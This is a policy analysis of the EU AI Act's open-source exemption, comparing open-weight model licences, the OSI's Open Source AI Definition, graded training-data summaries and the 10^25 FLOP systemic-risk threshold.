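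The OSI had rejected the open-source label soon after Llama 2 appeared. It objected that the licence's user threshold discriminates against particular companies and that the acceptable-use policy restricts the fields in which the model may be used. The OSI's definition of open-source software forbids both. The OSAI Index, Dingemanse and Liesenfeld's ranking, lists Llama 4's licence as not recognised by the OSI.

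Zuckerberg's point about innovation is fair, since most developers can use Llama freely and many have built on it. But it doesn't answer the OSI's objection, which is to the licence terms. Responsible use cannot explain the 700-million-user threshold either, because having many customers doesn't make a company dangerous. The novelty of AI also does little to support Meta's case. People can reasonably disagree about whether open-source AI must include training data, but rules against excluding competitors apply to model weights as easily as to software.

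On the Commission's reading, Llama does not qualify for the open-source exemption. The largest Llama models may be ineligible under any licence, because models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP are presumed to pose systemic risk. Calling Llama open source may still be openwashing, but it does not gain Meta the exemption in Article 53(2).

### Licences that pass and well-documented models that may not

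The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences let anyone use, change, share and sell the licensed material, provided they keep the copyright and licence notices. A company that releases its weights under either licence can get the exemption if it only adds the required information on architecture and use and does not collect personal data at the download page.

Mistral 7B is an example from the 2024 survey. Muse Glimmer is a newer one, and it shows that Meta can pass the licence test when it chooses to. Meta released the model under Apache 2.0 in August 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*. It has 30 billion parameters and was distilled from Meta's larger Muse Spark, meaning that Meta trained it to imitate the larger model.

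BloomZ is far better documented, but the Responsible AI Licence on its weights forbids some uses. BigScience's list of prohibited uses includes giving medical advice, making fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights, and publishing generated text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. Anyone who shares the model or a modified version must impose the same prohibitions on the next user.

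The ban on harmful automated decisions is likely to be acceptable under paragraph 84, because it protects fundamental rights. The ban on medical advice is more doubtful, since it applies even where a doctor checks every answer. The disclosure rule covers a shop's product descriptions as well as political propaganda, and failing to disclose in a product description poses no significant risk. The duty to pass the prohibitions on resembles copyleft and is probably acceptable if the prohibitions are. The Commission does not say whether one excessive clause disqualifies an otherwise acceptable licence, but its rule that all four rights must be present suggests that it does.

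The table compares scores from Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's 2024 survey with the probable outcome of the licence test alone.

| Model | Openness score (out of 14) | Licence for the weights | Passes the licence test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 12.5 | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
| BloomZ | 12 | Responsible AI Licence | Uncertain |
| Phi 3 | 6 | MIT | Yes |
| Mistral 7B | 5.5 | Apache 2.0 | Yes |
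| Command R+ | 3 | Non-commercial | No |
| Llama 3 | 2.5 | Llama community licence | No |

The two least open models in the table fail the test, so it has some use as a filter. But it treats OLMo and Mistral 7B alike, although only OLMo's team published its training data, and it puts BloomZ at a disadvantage to both. This is to be expected, because the test concerns permissions, while most of the survey's dimensions concern what the maker has published and explained.

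The exemption also helps the most open developers least. BigScience has already published most of what the technical documentation would contain, so if BloomZ failed the test, the team would mainly have to rearrange existing material and keep it up to date. The exemption saves more work for a company that has published only weights and a manual, which would otherwise have to write down its training process and test results for the AI Office. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's complaint about badly aimed incentives is more convincing here than in the case of Llama.

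### Muse Spark Open and the closed Muse Wonder

Meta has returned to the older kind of licence for its newest open-weight model. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), published on 15 October, presents a model for coding and agentic work with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time. Meta released the weights under its own Muse Model License, whose "limited commercial terms" let "many developers" use the model for free. This falls short of the Commission's test, which requires free use for all developers.

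*Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) summarises the terms. Companies that deploy the model and make more than $20 million a month across their whole business need a separate licence from Meta. Products must display "Built with Muse", users must agree to an acceptable-use policy, and the conditions also cover the model's outputs and derivatives. The terms allow internal research and internal applications.

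The revenue threshold affects far more companies than Llama's user threshold. It also fails more than one of the Commission's tests. A company above the threshold needs Meta's further permission to deploy the model, and if Meta charges for that permission, the arrangement matches the Commission's first example of monetisation. Lambert expects many developers to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. Such selective enforcement would not make the model eligible for the exemption, because the Commission wants the licence itself to guarantee free use.

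Three days before releasing Muse Spark Open, Meta launched Muse Wonder, a more capable model whose weights it keeps private. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, gave safety and capabilities as the reasons why "we will generally not open-source our most powerful models". Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, says the Act's exemption is built around this split between open and closed models. That description fits Muse Glimmer, but not Muse Spark Open if Lambert's summary of its licence is right. Muse Wonder cannot qualify under any licence while its weights remain private.

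Meta's language has become more careful, at least in writing. The announcement describes Muse Spark Open as "open-weight" and never as open source, though the product's name and Wang's choice of verb still make the difference between the two less clear.

### How firm the Commission's reading is

The Commission alone enforces the duties on general-purpose models, so its reading will decide the first cases. A provider that disagrees can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice, which has full power to review it. The Commission has promised to update the guidelines as technology and the market change, but in May 2026 the version on its page was still the one from July 2025.

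The rules on monetisation look the most open to challenge. Article 53(2) does not mention money, and under the Court's case law a recital cannot override the provisions it introduces. A provider that uses an Apache licence but collects personal data through a sign-up form could argue that it meets every condition in the article and that the Commission has added another. The Commission could answer that recital 103 only explains what "free" means, which is plausible when a provider charges a price but less so when it asks for an email address.

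Meta would have a harder time defending Llama, because Article 53(2) requires the licence to be "free and open-source" and recital 102 refers to users who can "freely" use and redistribute the model. Meta could argue that the licence only has to be one that "allows for" the four activities, and that Llama's allows them for nearly everyone. But the words "free and open-source" would add nothing to the article if any broad permission were enough.

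Paragraph 84 could also be challenged as too permissive, because the article contains no safety exception and the usual meaning of "open source" among programmers does not allow one. If the Court adopted that meaning, Llama would still not qualify, BloomZ would lose any chance it now has of qualifying, and Mistral 7B would still qualify.

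## What an open licence does not excuse: training data and systemic risk

A provider whose licence meets every requirement must still have a copyright policy and a summary of its training content. According to the European Commission's *Recital 104* page, this is because releasing a model under an open licence "does not necessarily reveal substantial information on the data set" behind it, or on how the provider complied with copyright law. A provider whose model carries systemic risk gets no exemption at all. Under the same recital, transparency and an open licence are not sufficient reason to excuse that provider from its obligations.

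This is in tension with the presumption of transparency in recital 102. The legislators evidently knew that a company could publish its weights and still keep its training data secret, which is most of what Liesenfeld and Dingemanse object to. They could have made disclosing the data a condition of the exemption, but they required only the summary.

### What the Open Source AI Definition asks for

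The OSI approved a much more demanding standard in October 2024, four months after the EU adopted the Act. Under version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. Programmers who want to study or modify ordinary software need its source code. For a trained model, the Open Source Initiative decided that they need three things:

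- data information, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system;
- the complete source code for processing the data, training the system and running it;
- the parameters, meaning the weights and other settings that came out of training.

The data information has to describe all the training data, including any that the developer cannot share. It has to cover where the data came from, how the developer selected and labelled it, and what the developer filtered out. It also has to list the datasets that are public or available from third parties, even for a fee, and where to get them. The same requirements apply whether a company calls its release a system, a model or just weights.

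| | OSAID 1.0 | Article 53(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Use, study, modify and share, for any purpose | Access, use, modify and distribute |
| Weights | Required | Required |
| Architecture | Required, as code | Information about it |
| Code for training and data processing | Required in full | Not required |
| Training data | Full description, plus lists of obtainable data | Not a condition, though the provider still owes the public summary |
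| Information on how to use the model | Not required as such | Required |
| Effect of systemic risk | None | Exemption lost |

Mistral's Mixtral model falls between the two standards. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* page reports that Mixtral failed, along with Llama 2, Grok and Microsoft's Phi-2, when volunteers tested the draft definition on existing systems. Its Apache 2.0 licence cannot have been the problem. It lacked data information and training code, neither of which Article 53(2) mentions. Five model families passed, including OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia and Google's older T5. BLOOM, the base model of BloomZ, would probably have passed with a different licence. The OSI stresses that these results are not certifications and that it will not review individual systems.

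The OSAID has no legal force under the Act, which predates it, does not refer to any outside definition and lists its own conditions. inno3's *Open Source and AI* accordingly treats the two as separate, coexisting approaches. A judge might consult the OSAID on what "open-source" means, but would have trouble reading a duty to publish training code into an article that lists what a provider must publish and omits code. *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) proposes a more practical use for the OSAID, as the minimum standard for projects that want EU funding, which would not require changing the Act.

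### The dispute over releasing the data

Many open-source developers think the OSAID is too weak because it requires only a description of the training data. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, argued that the public cannot reproduce a system without its training sets. Kühn, who works for the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that defends free software, blamed the OSI's decision that a definition no existing system could meet would be pointless. He did not claim to know the right rule, and expected the best minds to need at least a decade to find one. In the meantime, he wanted the OSI to call its text "recommendations". A reader on LWN, a Linux news site, quoted a warning that a "loophole that makes data optional" would devalue the term open source everywhere else.

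A post on the OSI's forum, *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI*, proposed a compromise in which developers would have to release their datasets but could use data that is openly accessible without being freely licensed. The OSI did not adopt it. A year later, Amanda Brock, who heads the industry group OpenUK, and Bruce Perens, who co-founded the OSI and wrote its original software definition, told FOSS Force in *Avoid OSAID* (2025) that they still opposed the OSI's AI definition.

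The OSI replies that training data is not source code. Its volunteers found that the training and data-processing code mattered more than the data to people who wanted to modify a model. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) also sets out legal arguments. Patients may allow a developer to train a medical model on their records but not to publish them. EU copyright law lets developers mine protected texts for training but not redistribute them. A rule that demanded all the data would limit open-source AI to models trained on freely shareable material, while closed competitors could train on other material as well.

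The medical example is convincing, but it only justifies withholding data that the developer cannot lawfully share. The OSI's FAQ limits withholding to such data and requires developers to share open training data, but the definition itself does not. It requires a description of all data and a list of what outsiders can already obtain, so a company may withhold a dataset that it owns and could lawfully publish, as long as it describes it. The critics are right about this gap, which the OSI could close by moving a sentence from the FAQ into the definition.

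Liesenfeld and Dingemanse object to any yes-or-no definition. They warned in the forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* that a single definition forms "a single pressure point" for corporate lobbies, and that a text vague about datasets would be ineffective, since datasets are where openness lags most. The OSI answers that open source is a threshold, which Linux and BSD both meet despite their very different licences.

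For a legal exemption, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) has the stronger case with its yes-or-no definition, because a provider either owes the AI Office a file or doesn't. For labels, opinion has moved towards the graded approach of Liesenfeld and Dingemanse. In May 2026 the G7 governments adopted a scale of openness meant to get beyond "a purely binary vision". The top grade is "Open Source AI with Open Data", followed by "Open Source AI". According to the OSI, a model with public weights counts as "Open Weights" if its licence is open-source and "Weights Available" if its licence is proprietary. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) applied the scale to 40 prominent models that were not closed and found that none reached the top two grades, with 20 rated Open Weights and 20 Weights Available.

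Article 53(2) therefore grants its exemption at roughly the third of the four grades. If the Act had reserved it for "Open Source AI", none of the 40 would have qualified, and the exemption would have helped only research projects such as OLMo.

### The training-content summary in practice

The summary is therefore the only information about an open model's data that must be made public. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse predicted in 2024 that its template would attract intense lobbying, and that the meaning of "sufficiently detailed" would become "a million dollar question". The AI Office published the template and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began.

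The template is a six-page form. The first part identifies the provider, the model and the types of data. The main part covers the data sources: public datasets, private datasets, material crawled from websites, data from the provider's own users, synthetic data and other sources. Providers can give less detail about licensed data. In the last part, the provider explains how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content. According to Slaughter and May's *Just in time*, providers must post the completed form on their website and wherever they distribute the model by the day the model goes on the EU market.

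Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* found that the template uses Open Future's classification of sources but leaves out much of the detail. Open Future had wanted exact figures for the size and make-up of the datasets, but the AI Office settled for broad ranges. Under recital 107, the summary should be comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, so it would not let a skilled person rebuild the model, as the OSAID's data information should. It is meant to help people such as authors and photographers find out whether a company used their work.

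In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) assessed the training-data summaries that the AI Act requires providers to publish. They divided the summary form into 242 items and marked each as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, giving more weight to the important ones. They then combined the marks into two scores, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find it and act on it). In January 2026, five months after the duty began, they found only five documents to score, none of them from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

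Apertus, the Swiss public model, did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's Phi-4 got 33% and 25% for a document that resembled the template, though Microsoft did not present it as the official summary. In the field for public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws". The other three, from Hugging Face, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image company Bria AI, scored between 71% and 95%.

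These scores measure how well a provider filled in the form, which is not quite the same as how much it revealed. Bria did well partly because it trained only on licensed data, and the template calls for little information about such data. The researchers also counted optional fields as compulsory, so a low score does not prove that a provider broke the law.

Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. By 7 August 2026 the same Dublin research group had found 39 and thought 20 were missing (AI Accountability Lab, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The summaries averaged about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most named Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so a website owner could not check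 whether a page was included.

By early December the group's tracker, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and 46 models without one. Ten of the 64 had at least a B+ on both counts, and none of the ten came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Mistral. A selection of the grades:

| Model | Weights | Transparency | Usefulness |
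|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Public | A | A+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | Public | C | C |
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | Public | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Public | D+ | D+ |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Private | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | Private | C | D+ |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | Public | None found | None found |

The large companies' open-weight models do no better here than closed ones, and DeepSeek's does worse. Among open-weight providers, only the small public and research projects are more forthcoming about their data, which counts against recital 102's assumption that publishing weights goes together with transparency. An exempt provider with a C-grade summary has told outsiders little about its training data, and it has no technical documentation for the AI Office to request.

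The AI Office can act on poor summaries. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported, and the Commission did not name the companies.

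### The 10^25 FLOP presumption and how to contest it

The 10^25 FLOP presumption is a proxy for whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The count is cumulative, and recital 111 includes fine-tuning and synthetic data generation as well as the main training run. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

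The provider can argue in its notification that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests, or poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the European Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from when the model crossed the compute threshold, so contesting the classification does not delay them.

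The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists what it should consider, including the model's size, its benchmark results and how many businesses use it. A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

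Once a model is in the category, its provider owes all the ordinary duties of a closed model's provider. It must also:

- evaluate the model by standard methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office;
- protect the model and the machines it runs on against theft and attack.

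These four extra duties are the expensive part, and providers of open models with systemic risk would owe them even if the Act let those models keep the exemption. The exemption would spare them only the two documentation files and the EU representative. Two of the four duties also fit open models badly. A provider has little reason to guard weights against theft after publishing them, and it may never hear of an incident on somebody else's computer.

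### The arguments about excluding open models

Supporters of the exclusion point out that nobody can recall published weights. According to recital 112 of the Act, early notice is especially important for planned open-source releases because compliance measures may be harder to carry out afterwards. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. On the Commission's reading, a person who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change takes more than a third of the original training compute, and removing refusals takes far less. That leaves the original developer as the only one with duties under this chapter, and it has to do most of its safety work before release.

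Some models are released with few refusals to remove. The safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking or dual-use biology, while Anthropic's Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's international chief says open models carry more risk by definition*). This is evidence of the models' willingness to comply, but it does not show how much GLM-5.2 would help an attacker.

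Guillaume Princen, the executive in Constantin's headline, sells closed models that compete with open ones, so his view should carry somewhat less weight. His chief executive, Dario Amodei, has taken the narrower position that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. The Act is closer to Amodei's position, since it withdraws the exemption only from models in the systemic-risk category and does not forbid anyone to publish weights.

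Opponents worry about cost and about who will be left to build such models. *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever*, by the OSI's executive director, Duane O'Brien, argues that restrictions on open models would hurt start-ups and small teams before they hurt the big laboratories. It addresses American proposals to restrict access, which go further than the EU's duties. In Europe, a start-up that downloads a systemic-risk model does not take over its provider's obligations. It could still lose out if the provider decided that releasing models in Europe was not worth the effort. The strongest models would then reach Europeans only through a few companies' paid services.

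An organisation that can pay for 10^25 FLOP of training can normally pay for testing and paperwork too. The duty to reduce risks is a more serious burden. A closed provider that finds a dangerous capability can monitor its users and block some of them, but an open provider may have no adequate measure except to keep the weights private. The Act could therefore prevent the open release of the most dangerous models without explicitly banning it, which supporters of the exclusion would consider a merit.

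Below that level, the law gives frontier developers neither an advantage nor a penalty for openness. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had not decided whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 when it launched the model in September 2026. If the model was in the systemic-risk category, the prospect of lighter paperwork could not have swayed that decision.

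### Capable models below the line

The remaining objection is that compute is a poor measure of danger, and here the opponents are largely right. A common rule of thumb puts the compute for a main training run at six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these only the active ones count. Applied to the figures that developers have published, the rule gives:

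| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 |

Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly four times the compute above which the Act presumes systemic risk, so a more open licence would not qualify it for the exemption. Meta released the model in July 2024 and therefore has until August 2027 to comply. Meta would also have a good case for contesting the classification, since the model no longer matches the most advanced ones.

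DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth as much compute as the Llama model and beat it on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek reported. The presumption therefore applies to the Llama model but not to the stronger DeepSeek-V3. Efficient training let capable open models stay under the threshold in 2025, at least if their developers did not use much compute in later training stages, which the rule of thumb leaves out.

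It is less clear that the newest ones can. A model with 42 billion active parameters, like Muse Spark Open, reaches 10^25 FLOP after training on about 40 trillion tokens, before any fine-tuning. The status of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in November 2026, depends on its total training compute, which Moonshot must report to the Commission if it is over the threshold. If it is under, the Commission could still designate the model. It would have grounds to consider this, because in August the AI Accountability Lab cited press reports that the earlier Kimi K3 was comparable with the larger American models. The Lab's tracker doesn't list any Kimi model, either among those whose summaries it found or among those whose summaries are missing.

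The Act deals with efficiently trained models through designation, but this works badly for open weights. The Commission needs evidence of what a model can do, and it usually gets that evidence after release, when a duty to reduce risks can achieve least. The Commission must also adjust the threshold as technology changes, but lowering it far enough to cover another DeepSeek-V3 would also take the exemption away from Apertus, one of the best-documented models in Europe.
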